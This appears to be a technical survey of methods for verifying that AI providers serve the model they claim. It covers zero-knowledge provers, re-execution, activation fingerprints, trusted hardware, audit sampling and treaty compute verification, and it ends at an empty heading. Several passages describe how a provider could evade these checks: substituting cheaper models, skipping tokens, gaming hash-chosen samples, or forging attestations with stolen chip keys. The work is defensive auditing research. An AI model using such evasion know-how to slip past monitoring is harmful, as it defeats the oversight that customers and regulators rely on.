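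Chen attributes the latest tenfold gain to three changes: a compiler that expresses matrix products, attention and other linear operations as a single type of constraint; a lookup method for exponentials whose proving time grows more slowly than the size of the table; and proving in batches and in parallel. Chen's summary gives neither the hardware nor the length of the text, so Chen's 1.5 seconds cannot be compared with the 0.3 seconds per token that zkAgent achieves on 512-token texts.

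Proving speed for large models has improved more slowly, but still quickly. Between zkLLM in 2024 and FlashProve in November 2026, the proving time per token per billion parameters fell 54-fold, or roughly fivefold per year. If newer GPUs account for a factor of about 3.5 over this period, as estimated for Sable from the number of cores, better methods and software improved speed about threefold per year. Newer GPUs also run the model itself faster, so only this threefold improvement reduces the overhead.

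FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on the event where Chen spoke, calls real-time proofs for the most advanced models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years". Whether that happens depends on how much of the recent progress developers can repeat.

### Which gains can continue

Several of the largest gains came from changes that a developer can make only once. For example, a prover that already covers a whole reply with one proof cannot save the same work again. Moving from CPUs to GPUs is also a one-time change, and after it provers improve only as fast as GPUs do.

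Smaller finite fields have similar limits. Sable's intermediate values barely fit in its 31-bit field, so a smaller field would require splitting them into pieces, which would add work.

Better software can still help. Before building Sable, Solberg estimated how long each proof should take if the GPU ran close to its published speed:

| Text | Estimated | Measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 38 s | 92.5 s | 2.5 |
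| Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 146 s | 253 s | 1.7 |
| 16,384 tokens | 254 s | 398 s | 1.6 |

Proving speed has the most room for improvement on the shortest text because the GPU spends much of its time there on thousands of small steps that it can't fully parallelize. Solberg suggests combining these into fewer, larger steps. However, the estimate ignores such delays, so it may be impossible for any prover to reach. Some parts of the prover are already well optimized. Solberg compared three of Sable's core operations with those of another GPU library and found that none of the libraries tested would make the prover faster overall.

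Model developers could also make their models easier to prove. In a text of 16,384 tokens, about half of Sable's work goes into attention. In some current models, most layers attend only to a limited span of preceding tokens. This design would remove most of the attention scores from the proof and could make proving almost twice as fast. The model would also run faster, so the overhead would fall by less than the proving time.

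For the dense models and text lengths that Sable has tested, software improvements and limited attention might together make proof generation about three times as fast. Matching the 2,400-fold gain for GPT-2 would require new mathematical methods or chips much better suited to generating proofs than today's GPUs.

### Cost per million tokens

Solberg uses a public rental price of $2.50 per hour for the RTX PRO 6000. The table below applies this price to every GPU, which probably overstates the cost for zkLLM's older A100. The table assumes each GPU is always busy and leaves out set-up. For comparison, it includes the cost of running Qwen2.5-32B in FP8 on the same GPU with 32 requests at once, and the prices that Willison (2026) lists for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model.

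| | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Running Qwen2.5-32B, prompt tokens | $0.08 |
| Running Qwen2.5-32B, reply tokens | $1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompt tokens | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reply tokens | $1.20 |
| FlashProve, batches of 24 | $6.20 |
| Attestable | $9.00–13.10 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | $10.70–16.90 |
| zkLLM | $270 |

Proving a token with one of the newer systems costs about 5 to 14 times as much as buying a reply token from Luna, and 31 to 85 times as much as buying a prompt token. Luna's price includes a profit margin and its size is not public, so this comparison shows only the scale of the added cost.

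For a request with a prompt of 3,584 tokens and a reply of 512, Luna would charge about 0.13 cents. A Sable proof for the same number of tokens costs 6.4 cents, or 48 times as much. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a reply of 3,072, Luna's price rises to 0.39 cents while the proof still costs 6.4 cents, so the ratio falls to about 16.

FlashProve costs the least per token processed but can cost by far the most per token checked. A proof for one full-length request costs about 0.65 cents, so checking a million tokens would cost about $6,500 if each proof checked only one token.

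## Cheaper ways to check inference

Anyone who has the weights of Qwen2.5-32B and a GPU can check a text by re-running the model, for less than a hundredth of the price of proving it with Sable. Other cheap checks use secure chips, a second provider or a small random sample of the calculation. How fast provers need to be depends partly on whether people can rely on these checks instead.

### Re-running the model with a shared seed

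Checking inference by re-running it is complicated because the second run doesn't always produce the same text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and gave 80 different replies. A checker needs a way to tell differences caused by rounding from cheating.

The Token-DiFR method relies on how most serving software samples tokens. The software uses a seed to generate a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. A checker with the same seed adds the same random numbers, so only differences in the scores can change the choice.

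Suppose a reply contains the word "sofa", and the checker computes a total of 7.31 for "mat" and 7.30 for "sofa". Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01. If the total for "sofa" were 4.80, the gap would be 2.51, and a different model would be the more likely explanation. The checker caps very large gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs. It needs only one pass over the finished text, and the provider sends only the reply.

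When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Storing the attention keys and values in 8 bits is a subtler change, and detecting it typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The test also finds unintentional errors. Anthropic once had a bug that kept its servers from picking the most likely tokens, and nobody noticed for weeks.

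Tolerating rounding makes small deviations harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted runs from several types of GPU as honest, they could no longer use their standard score to reliably distinguish a sampling temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps helped. For subtle changes, the verdict also applies to a batch of replies rather than a single reply, so a provider that cheated on only a few replies in each batch might go undetected.

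The provider must also let customers set the seed. Otherwise, a customer can still request greedy replies, which need no seed, but a dishonest provider could use the full model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

### Fingerprints of the model's activations

A provider can make the check more sensitive by sending some of the model's intermediate values. In Ong and colleagues' TOPLOC method, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer every 32 tokens. Large values work well because rounding rarely changes them much.

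Storing each of the 128 values with its position would take 6 bytes, or 768 bytes in total. The provider instead finds a polynomial that returns each value given its position, and sends the polynomial's 128 coefficients at 2 bytes each. With the modulus, this comes to 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. The checker runs the text through the model, finds its own 128 largest activations, and uses the polynomial to look up the provider's values at those positions.

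Ong and colleagues reject a reply if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its size. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software had at most 28 mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model caused at least 125.

Karvonen and colleagues propose a more compact fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which multiplies the activations by a random matrix to compress them into a few numbers. It detected 4-bit weights after only two tokens. The following table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to detect 8-bit attention storage with an AUC of 0.999:

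| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both sides on H200 GPUs | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200 GPUs | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, checker on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

A FlashProve proof of a 1,024-token request takes up about 18,000 bytes per token.

A fingerprint shows that a text matches a set of activations, but not that the model generated the text. A provider could generate the reply with a small model and then pass it through the large one to get a valid fingerprint. This saves money because the large model can process a finished text several times faster than it can generate one. Combining the fingerprint with the seed check would reveal the substitution.

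Some changes also barely affect the last layer. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that TOPLOC missed noise in early layers, small edits to the weights and swapped words in the prompt. Its own method, in which the provider opens commitments to selected layers, improved detection of forged prompts by 48% and does not require the checker to run the model.

Anyone with suitable hardware can use DiFR or TOPLOC to check an open model, but only the developer and those it trusts with the weights can use them to check a closed one, which excludes ordinary customers.

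### Opening random paths through a committed record

Anchuri and colleagues' method lets a checker who doesn't have the weights test a small part of the computation. The provider builds a hash tree over every activation in the run and sends the checker the root hash. The checker picks one of the output numbers at random, and the provider reveals that number, all the numbers from the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The checker recomputes the number, picks one of its inputs at random, and repeats the test layer by layer until it reaches the prompt.

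Checking a whole path through the model's layers works better than checking isolated numbers. When a provider uses the wrong model, most of the discrepancies appear in late layers, so a single check in an early layer would probably find nothing.

Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388.3 seconds on the same computer. The proof is about 1.7 MB if the checker has the weights and 3.4 MB if it has only a commitment to them, and checking takes 12 milliseconds.

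Dividing one time by the other gives a 67,000-fold advantage, but the two times may cover different amounts of text. The committed matrices have 64 rows, presumably one per token. If the zkLLM run covered 2,048 tokens, as in its developers' tests, a commitment for that many tokens would take about 0.19 seconds, and the advantage would be about 2,000-fold.

The method relies on a separability assumption, which holds that if two models give clearly different outputs, their activations differ in so many places that a random path will reveal the difference. To test this, Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts. The activations differed in every block of layers, with average differences from 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge records by adjusting false activations to fit the committed weights. None of the forgeries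 came close to passing on any of 3.5 million paths.

These results cover a few models and a few kinds of attack, and a better attack may exist. The assumption also does not cover models whose outputs are nearly identical to the original's, such as a lightly compressed copy.

A provider could also run the correct model and falsify a single number, for example by raising one token's final score until that token wins. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a path that starts at a random score has a 1 in 32,000 chance of finding the false one. The checker could always start at the winning token, but the provider could then alter a number deeper in the network. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, the checker needs about 2,800 paths for an even chance of catching one false number. At 3.4 MB each, these paths total almost 10 GB, not far below the size of the model. Anchuri and colleagues describe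 security against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

The checker must choose each path after the provider has committed to its record. If a hash of the record determined the path, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, the provider could try slightly different records until the path missed the false number. Someone who sees the result later therefore has to trust that the checker chose the path at random. Opening parts of the record also reveals some weights and activations, so the method in its current form does not suit secret models.

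### Trusted hardware

Some processors from Intel and NVIDIA can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operator never receives, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The hardware also signs an attestation, a report identifying the software loaded at launch, which anyone can check using the manufacturer's public key. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) tie the report to a particular reply by including hashes of the prompt and the reply in the signed data.

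This gives customers much of what a proof offers. The provider can keep the weights secret and serve its usual floating-point model without converting it to integers.

The protection also slows inference very little. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, tested a 229-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs and found that turning on the protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

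Badly configured software can lose 30 to 40% of its performance, mainly because each instruction from the host computer to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer over an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

Results for the older H100 are less favourable. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found throughput losses of 4 to 8%, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that replies took 21 to 30% longer. Even a 30% increase is far smaller than FlashProve's 72-fold overhead.

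In return, everyone must trust the chip maker to design the hardware without serious flaws and to protect its signing keys. Chan and colleagues note that earlier secure processors had side-channel weaknesses, which let attackers infer secrets from effects such as timing. Asad and Grunseid tested only speed, not whether the protection holds.

Physical attacks are particularly worrying because the provider being checked often controls the building where the servers stand. In 2025, researchers showed that people who can attach equipment to a server's memory can extract secret keys and use them to sign false attestations. A provider with such a key could run any model on any machine and still send customers a valid attestation. The theft would also cast doubt on older attestations, because a forger could backdate new ones. A proof system has no secret key that a thief could use to forge proofs.

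### Refereed re-execution

Customers can also pay two providers to run the same model on the same prompt and compare the replies. If the replies differ, someone has to decide which is right. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a referee with an ordinary computer can do this.

Both providers hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in the model. Suppose their hashes first differ at the output of operation 612. The providers agree on its input, so the referee repeats that one operation on the same input and rejects the provider that got it wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model, so the customer can act as referee.

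The method finds the correct reply if at least one provider is honest. If all of them return the same false reply, there is no dispute, so the error goes undetected. Every provider also needs the model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret would have to share them with an outside firm.

Honest providers' results must match bit for bit, or the referee would blame one of them for a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. Llama-3.1-8B took 98% longer to run with RepOps than with standard software. Two providers using RepOps therefore use about four times as much GPU time as one ordinary run.

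Arun and colleagues compared this with an overhead of at least 10,000 for cryptographic proofs. The advantage shrinks to about 18-fold against FlashProve's overhead of 72. It may be even smaller in practice, because RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while commercial providers use shorter number formats and split large models across several GPUs.

Newer serving software makes exact repetition more practical. *Vosti* (2026) is a serving system with a machine-checked proof that, for a fixed model and server configuration, the model's scores depend only on the tokens in the request, and not on what else the server is processing. A second provider would therefore have to copy the first one's setup to reproduce the scores. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server instead generates tokens at full speed, replays them in a fixed order of operations, and rolls back whenever the two versions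 disagree.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows for rounding differences instead of preventing them. The provider runs its normal software and publishes a hash of the result. The result becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set time. A challenger re-runs the model and narrows the disagreement down to one operation. The provider's result for that operation must lie within the worst-case rounding error or, for a stricter test, within the range that Yao and colleagues measured on four types of GPU. A committee with an honest majority applies the stricter test.

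The measured limits are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case ones. On Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4% of simulated attacks passed the test based on worst-case limits, and none passed the test based on measured limits. The system adds only 0.3% to response time, but it protects nobody unless someone re-runs replies and challenges false ones. Customers also have to wait for the challenge period to end before they can rely on a reply, and Chan and colleagues give seven days as typical for systems of this type.

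### Hidden test tokens in private inference

In private inference, the provider runs the model on an encrypted prompt that it cannot read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to test the provider. The customer hides three test tokens at random places in the prompt and sets the attention rules so that these tokens do not affect the others. A trusted party has already computed the correct scores for a large public collection of such tokens. If the provider returns different scores, it ran a different model.

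The test easily detects even small changes to the model. Scores differed by a total of at most 10.9 between honest runs, while a single step of further training changed them by at least 471. The test adds just over 2% to the computation for a 128-token prompt.

The provider could still skip real tokens. If it skips one of the 131 tokens at random, it avoids all three test tokens 98% of the time. To prevent this, the customer can add one of 100 secret noise patterns to every real token and check each output for the same pattern. This reduces the provider's chance of success to at most 1%.

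The noise check can also reject honest work. It identifies the pattern correctly at about 99% of positions, but the customer accepts only if every position is correct. If errors were independent, an honest run on 128 tokens would pass only 28% of the time. Tolerating a few errors would solve this but let the provider skip a few tokens.

Pal and colleagues report that their method is about 15 times as fast as zkLLM. They tested both on Llama-2-7B with a 128-token prompt:

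| Length of reply | Private inference with test tokens | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 22 s | 370 s |
| 10 tokens | 228 s | 3,889 s |
| 100 tokens | 2,260 s | 35,860 s |

zkLLM's time grows almost in proportion to the length of the reply, which implies a separate proof for each token. Going by zkLLM's published times, a single proof of the prompt and the whole 100-token reply should take less than a third as long as private inference. The 15-fold advantage therefore applies only to very short replies, and only against a prover from 2024.

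Private inference is worth paying for mainly for customers who want to keep their prompts secret, and they can add the test tokens at almost no extra cost. The version in the table splits the encrypted prompt between two servers, which can read the prompt and find the test tokens if they collude. The method also assumes that the weights are public.

### When only a cryptographic proof will do

| Method | Cost | Who must hold the weights | Can a third party check later? | Strength of the guarantee |
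|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running with a shared seed | One fast pass per checked reply | Provider and checker | Yes, with the weights and seed | Statistical, strongest for large batches |
| Activation fingerprints | One fast pass, plus up to about 32 bytes per token | Provider and checker | Yes, with the weights | Statistical, and does not show which model wrote the text |
| Random paths | Milliseconds, plus 1.7–3.4 MB | Provider | Only if it trusts the choice of path | Statistical, and can miss small changes |
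| Trusted hardware | About 1–8% of throughput if well configured | Provider | Yes, while the chip's keys stay secret | Depends on the chip and its maker |
| Refereed re-execution | About four ordinary runs | At least two providers | Only if it trusts one of the providers | Exact if one provider is honest |
| Hidden test tokens | About 2% on top of slow private inference | Provider's servers | No | Statistical, if the servers do not collude |
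| Cryptographic proof | Roughly 50–100 times the running time | Provider | Yes, anyone can | Exact for the integer model, with a negligible chance of error |

Only a cryptographic proof will work when no outsider may hold the weights and the checker does not trust the provider's hardware. Two rival governments verifying each other's models would probably be in this position, because neither would hand over its weights and each would suspect the other of tampering with its chips.

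A proof may also be necessary when a single reply matters a lot, for example in a lawsuit years later. Statistical tests are poor at detecting subtle changes in one short reply, and by the time of the lawsuit someone may have extracted the keys from the chip that signed the attestation. Anyone with the original fingerprint could still check a proof, as long as its cryptography remained secure.

Karvonen and colleagues think such cases are uncommon and call Token-DiFR alone sufficient for "most verification scenarios". A provider that cheats to save money has to cheat regularly, so re-running a small random sample of its replies will expose it. This is convincing for open models, because anyone can re-run the replies at very low cost. A company with a closed model could let an auditor re-run replies on its premises without removing the weights, but the public would have to trust the auditor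 and the machines.

One of DiFR's authors works at Anthropic, which released FlashProve a year later. Anthropic can use DiFR to check its own servers, but its customers cannot, because they do not have Claude's weights.

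## How much proving an audit needs

The number of proofs that customers of a closed model need depends heavily on their purpose. Proving every reply from a large service could take 100,000 GPUs, while proving a random sample large enough to expose regular cheating would take one GPU less than a day.

### Four levels of demand

Customers or regulators could demand a proof with every reply, a proof of every reply later, proofs of a random sample, or a proof only when someone challenges a reply. The table compares how much computing these options would need for a hypothetical service that uses Llama 4 Maverick to answer a billion requests a day, each 1,024 tokens long. Based on FlashProve's measurements, running the model would take about 1,100 to 1,500 H100s.

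| Demand | Proofs per day | H100s for proving | Proving time relative to running the model | Time until a proof is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every reply | 1 billion | 681,000 | 460–600 times | 1 minute |
| Every reply, later | 1 billion | 107,000 | 72–94 times | 4 minutes or more |
| One reply in 1,000 | 1 million | 107 | 7–9% | 4 minutes or more |
| 1,000 challenges a day | 1,000 | 1 | Less than 0.1% | 1 minute |

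Immediate proofs need the most GPUs because the provider can't wait to fill a batch and must prove each request by itself, at 17 tokens per second instead of 111. The provider also needs enough GPUs for the busiest hour of the day, so the true number of GPUs would be higher than 681,000.

If the proofs can come later, the provider can use full batches and catch up on proving at night. It would still pay about $6.4 million a day for GPUs at $2.50 per hour, and the proofs would add 18.8 petabytes of data a day.

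*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) calls this delayed approach "predict, then prove" and recommends it where a model's performance has to remain auditable for a long time, for example in medicine. The provider can decide later which replies to prove, as long as it keeps what the prover needs. With an integer model, the prompt, the reply and the seed are enough, because the prover can recompute everything else. At 4 bytes per token, a billion requests averaging 1,000 tokens each take up about 4 terabytes.

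South and colleagues also describe challenges, in which a customer pays for a proof of a particular reply. Customers would probably challenge replies that look suspicious, but a reply from the wrong model often looks fine. Challenging replies at random avoids this problem, and the customer can calculate how many challenges are enough.

### The number of random checks

If a share c of all replies came from the wrong model, a random check misses the cheating with a probability of 1 − c. The chance that n checks all miss it is

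(1 − c)ⁿ

An auditor who wants to detect the cheating with 95% probability needs this to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − c)

which is roughly 3/c when c is small. The times in this table are for FlashProve on one H100, with 1,024 tokens per request and full batches:

| Share of false replies | Checks for 95% detection | Proving time | Checks for 99% detection | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
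| 10% | 29 | 4.5 minutes | 44 | 7 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 46 minutes | 459 | 71 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.7 hours | 4,603 | 11.8 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3.2 days | 46,050 | 4.9 days |

The formula does not include the total number of requests, so a service with a billion requests a day needs no more checks than one with a million. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing language models, emphasizes this point. For the hypothetical service above, proving 2,995 replies a day would cost about $19 and add less than 0.03% to the computation.

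Checking the proofs could take longer than producing them. The 2,995 proofs total 56 GB, and checking them on one processor thread would take 17.5 hours. Extra threads speed up FlashProve's verifier only slightly, from 21 seconds per proof with one thread to 17 with 24. An auditor with 24 threads would therefore do better to check 24 proofs at once, one per thread, which could reduce the total to under an hour if the computer has enough memory.

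A test that sometimes misses false replies requires a larger sample. *IMMACULATE* gives the example of a test that detects only 1% of false replies, used on a provider that cheats on 10% of requests. Each check has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 probability of exposing the provider, so the auditor needs about 3,000 checks instead of 29.

The same applies to FlashProve's default setting, which proves only one token per request. An auditor could ask for a proof of the token at a random position in each reply. If a cheaper model would have chosen the same token at four positions out of five, the check would detect a false reply only a fifth of the time. For a provider that cheats on 1% of requests, the sample would grow from 299 to 1,497 and the proving time from 46 minutes to 3.8 hours. Sable avoids this problem for models with public weights by proving whole replies. At 92.5 seconds per text of 4,096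 tokens, it would need 7.7 hours to prove 299 texts and 3.2 days for 2,995.

These sample sizes are also valid only if honest replies always pass. If a provider serves a floating-point model and proves an integer one, some honest replies fail, and the auditor has to look for an unusually high failure rate instead of a single failure. For Maverick, if a provider used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, and that model differed at 20% of positions, 6.93% of single-token checks would fail, compared with 6.8% for an honest provider. Detecting this with 95% probability, while wrongly accusing an honest provider 5% of the time, would take about 400,000 checks, or six weeks on one H100. That is more than 260 times the proving needed when the provider serves the integer model.

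### Conditions for a valid sample

The provider has to commit to every prompt and reply before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could give customers a cheaper model's replies and run the right model only for the auditor. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes this attack and a way to prevent it, in which the provider commits to a trace of the model's internal features before the verifier asks a question. Every dishonest strategy tested either failed the statistical check or took almost as long as running the right model. For an audit with proofs, the provider could hash each request with its reply and, every hour, publish the root of a tree built from those hashes.

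The sample also has to be unpredictable to the provider. An auditor can pick it at random after the provider has published its record. If a hash of the record picks the sample, the provider can try slightly different records until one gives a favorable sample, as it can with random paths.

Song calculates how much this matters when sampling operations within a single reply. If half of the operations are false, each sample halves the provider's chance of escaping detection. For samples chosen by a hash, Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and keeps the total chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, which takes 105 samples in each of three groups. When the random numbers come from outside, Song allows for 2³⁰ attempts and accepts a chance of 2⁻²⁰, which takes 51 samples per group. Applied to whole requests, the stricter standard would raise the sample for c = 1% from 299 requests to about 7,200, and the proving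 time from 46 minutes to 18.6 hours.

A complete record is harder to guarantee, because no sample can include a request that the provider left out. Customers can help by checking that their own requests are in the hash tree. If a provider omits 1,000 requests and one customer in a hundred checks, the chance that nobody notices is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But customers can't check for requests that the provider's own staff or programs send to the model.

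Finally, the check has to cover the part that the provider altered. In Song's example, the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply has 500, so writing the reply takes only about 5% of the computation. If the provider read the prompt with the right model but wrote the reply with a cheaper one, most random checks across all the operations would test work that was done correctly. Song therefore samples the generated part separately. With FlashProve, a provider could cheat on everything beyond the first 1,024 tokens without risk of detection.

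Cheating aimed at one customer is hard to find in a sample of all traffic. Suppose one customer sends 1,000 of the service's billion requests and gets half of the replies from the wrong model. An auditor who samples from all requests would need about 6 million checks, which would take 640 days on one H100. If the customer picks the sample from their own requests, five checks are enough.

### Confirming that the evaluated model is the deployed one

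*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary access to the models were generally not enough to confirm that a provider was serving the model evaluators had tested. Without that confirmation, an auditor who certifies a model before its release has to either repeat the evaluation on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every later conversation as one with a potentially uncertified model, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026).

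With proofs for a sample of public replies, anyone could compare the fingerprint in those proofs with the fingerprint of the tested weights. An evaluator without access to the weights can get the tested weights' fingerprint by asking for proofs of some answers during the evaluation. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version is running as achievable with current methods and commercially useful, partly because it would also protect AI companies from their own insiders.

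A few hundred proofs per audit are enough for this purpose, so speed is not the obstacle. The integer model is a bigger problem, because the provider would have to serve it and the evaluator would have to test it. Context length is also a problem, because many safety evaluations have a model use other programs over a long task, and the transcripts can be far longer than FlashProve's 1,024 tokens or Sable's 16,384.

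A model's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions and sampling settings. If the fingerprint covers only the weights, a provider could change the instructions after the evaluation and still produce valid proofs. Song's fingerprint combines separate commitments to the weights and to the instructions and settings. A provider that changes its instructions gets a new fingerprint without committing to the weights again, and the evaluator can see that something has changed.

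### Proving benchmark scores

If a company keeps its weights secret, outsiders can't verify the benchmark scores it publishes. South and colleagues built a system that proves the model's answer to each test question and links all the proofs to one hash of the weights. A customer can later challenge a reply and check whether the proof for that reply contains the same hash.

The tests covered small models, including networks that recognize handwritten digits, a face generator, and nanoGPT, a small language model that replicates GPT-2. All the proofs for the digit test took up less than 100 MB. For language models, the system needed a separate proof for each token, but it could produce these proofs in parallel because the model had already written the whole text.

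The company can publish the proofs in several ways. The simplest is to release them all with the model's answers, so that anyone can calculate the score, but competitors could then use the answers to train a copy of the model. The company can also produce one more proof that confirms the others are valid and reveals only the score. This hides the answers but also prevents outsiders from finding weaknesses in them. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where a high overall accuracy can hide much lower accuracy for some groups of people.

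Newer provers are fast enough to do this for large models. The multiple-choice test MMLU, for example, needs only a single-token answer to each question. If every question fits into 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could prove all 14,042 answers in about 36 hours on one H100, for $90. The company could instead commit to all its answers and prove only a random sample. If all 299 proofs in the sample pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers are misreported, so the published score is probably correct to within a percentage point.

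Long answers are harder to prove, and many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A programming benchmark also requires someone to run the code the model wrote, and a proof of the model's answers does not cover that step.

A proven score can still be misleading if the company trained the model on the test questions. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing new questions after the company has committed to the weights.

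### Detecting tampered servers

An attacker who breaks into an AI company's servers could replace the model or alter its replies. An ordinary digital signature would reveal changes made to the text after it leaves the server, with almost no computation, but it does not help when the attacker controls the server that signs.

The company can also re-run a sample of replies on a separate machine, which takes much less computation than proving them. Proofs are more useful if attackers may control that machine as well, or if the company has to convince outsiders. An attacker who controls the prover can stop it from working but cannot make it produce a valid proof of a false reply.

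How much proving the company needs depends on the attack. A few thousand random checks would probably reveal an attacker who replaces the model for one request in a thousand. But an attacker might alter only ten replies out of a billion, such as those that approve a payment or write security software. Finding one of them with 95% probability would take 300 million checks a day, which would require about 32,000 H100s running continuously, so proving speed is the main obstacle to detecting such rare changes.

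The company could instead prove only the replies with the most serious consequences. South and colleagues suggest that in high-risk settings, users should wait for a proof before they act on a result. With FlashProve, proving and checking a text of up to 1,024 tokens would take about 80 seconds. That is acceptable for a large bank transfer but slow for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, and the agent's transcript would soon exceed the 1,024-token limit.

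### Checking limits on AI development

Anthropic writes that proofs of inference could become one tool for checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements", rules that slow down AI development. According to Razzaq, regulators could use them to enforce the use of approved models and to confirm that certain chips are serving a model and not training a new one.

A regulator could compare the number of tokens in a company's record with the number its chips can process. If each chip can serve 8,000 tokens per second and the record accounts for 7,900 per chip, the chips have little time left for other work. Proofs of randomly chosen replies would show that the recorded replies are genuine.

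This works only if the regulator knows about all the chips, and even then the company could list copies of old requests to make idle chips look busy. The company can also use an approved model to generate training data for that model's successor, and the proof would look the same as one for a customer's request.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing time, with details such as the user, the model and the type of work, and publish the share that goes to research on more capable AI. In the paper's example, this share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not withstand serious attempts at cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

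### Re-execution first, proofs second

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has designed a system for the hardest case, an agreement between rival countries that suspect each other of cheating. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, the opponent is a whole government working with all of its country's AI companies. The design uses re-execution as "plan A" and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B", in case they mature and become the better choice.

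Simple devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves the AI servers and send hashes of it to the other country, so the system does not rely on the company to keep a complete record. The company stores the full data. Later, the other country picks some hashes at random, and the company has to enter the matching data into a sealed set of computers, which re-run the work and report only what both sides agreed to disclose. Each side can use its own machines and compare the results, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

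The taps do not interpret the data they hash, so the other country cannot tell from a hash whether it belongs to a prompt, a reply or something else. The online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that the company list which hashes belong to which files. Nobody has to trust the list, because a random check would also reveal a false entry.

Cankaya prefers re-execution mainly for practical reasons. Cankaya wants a system that works with existing AI chips, avoids unproven technology and is ready within weeks or months of an agreement. It should also be usable for new questions as the rules change, including questions about training, which FlashProve and Sable do not cover.

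Cost is another reason. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Spending the full 10% on FlashProve would pay for proving one token in every 720 to 940, and spending 1% would pay for one in every 7,200 to 9,400. Cankaya also expects automated checks of millions of workloads a day. Proving a million requests a day, each of 1,024 tokens, would take about 107 H100s, while re-running them once would take one or two.

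A much smaller sample could be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya draws on a result by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell about opponents who want to avoid detection. Such opponents have no reason to cheat when the probability of detection times their loss if caught exceeds their gain from cheating. If a company would gain $1 million by cheating and lose $100 million if caught, a detection probability just above 1% would be enough. When one reply in a thousand is false, checking 11 replies reaches that probability.

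Deterrence also requires both sides to agree on what a failed check means. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A country that can always blame a malfunction has less to fear from the checks, but the agreement will collapse if its rival treats every error as a violation. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for false alarms first and agree on how to investigate failures. Proofs in exact integer arithmetic would remove disputes over rounding, though a crashed prover and a dishonest one could still look the same from outside.

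Faster proofs would replace only the sealed computers in this design. The countries would still need the taps, guards and inspections, because a proof about one workload cannot show that there were no others. The researchers at the AViD workshop discussed sensors that measure a data centre's power use, which could reveal activity missing from the record. These measurements are coarse, but they reveal fewer business secrets.

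The two positions are closer than they may seem. At the same workshop, Roy Rinberg, who worked on FlashProve at Anthropic, presented a prototype for re-running models. Re-running models suits Cankaya's design because the weights can stay in the building.

### Legal requirements and use in 2026

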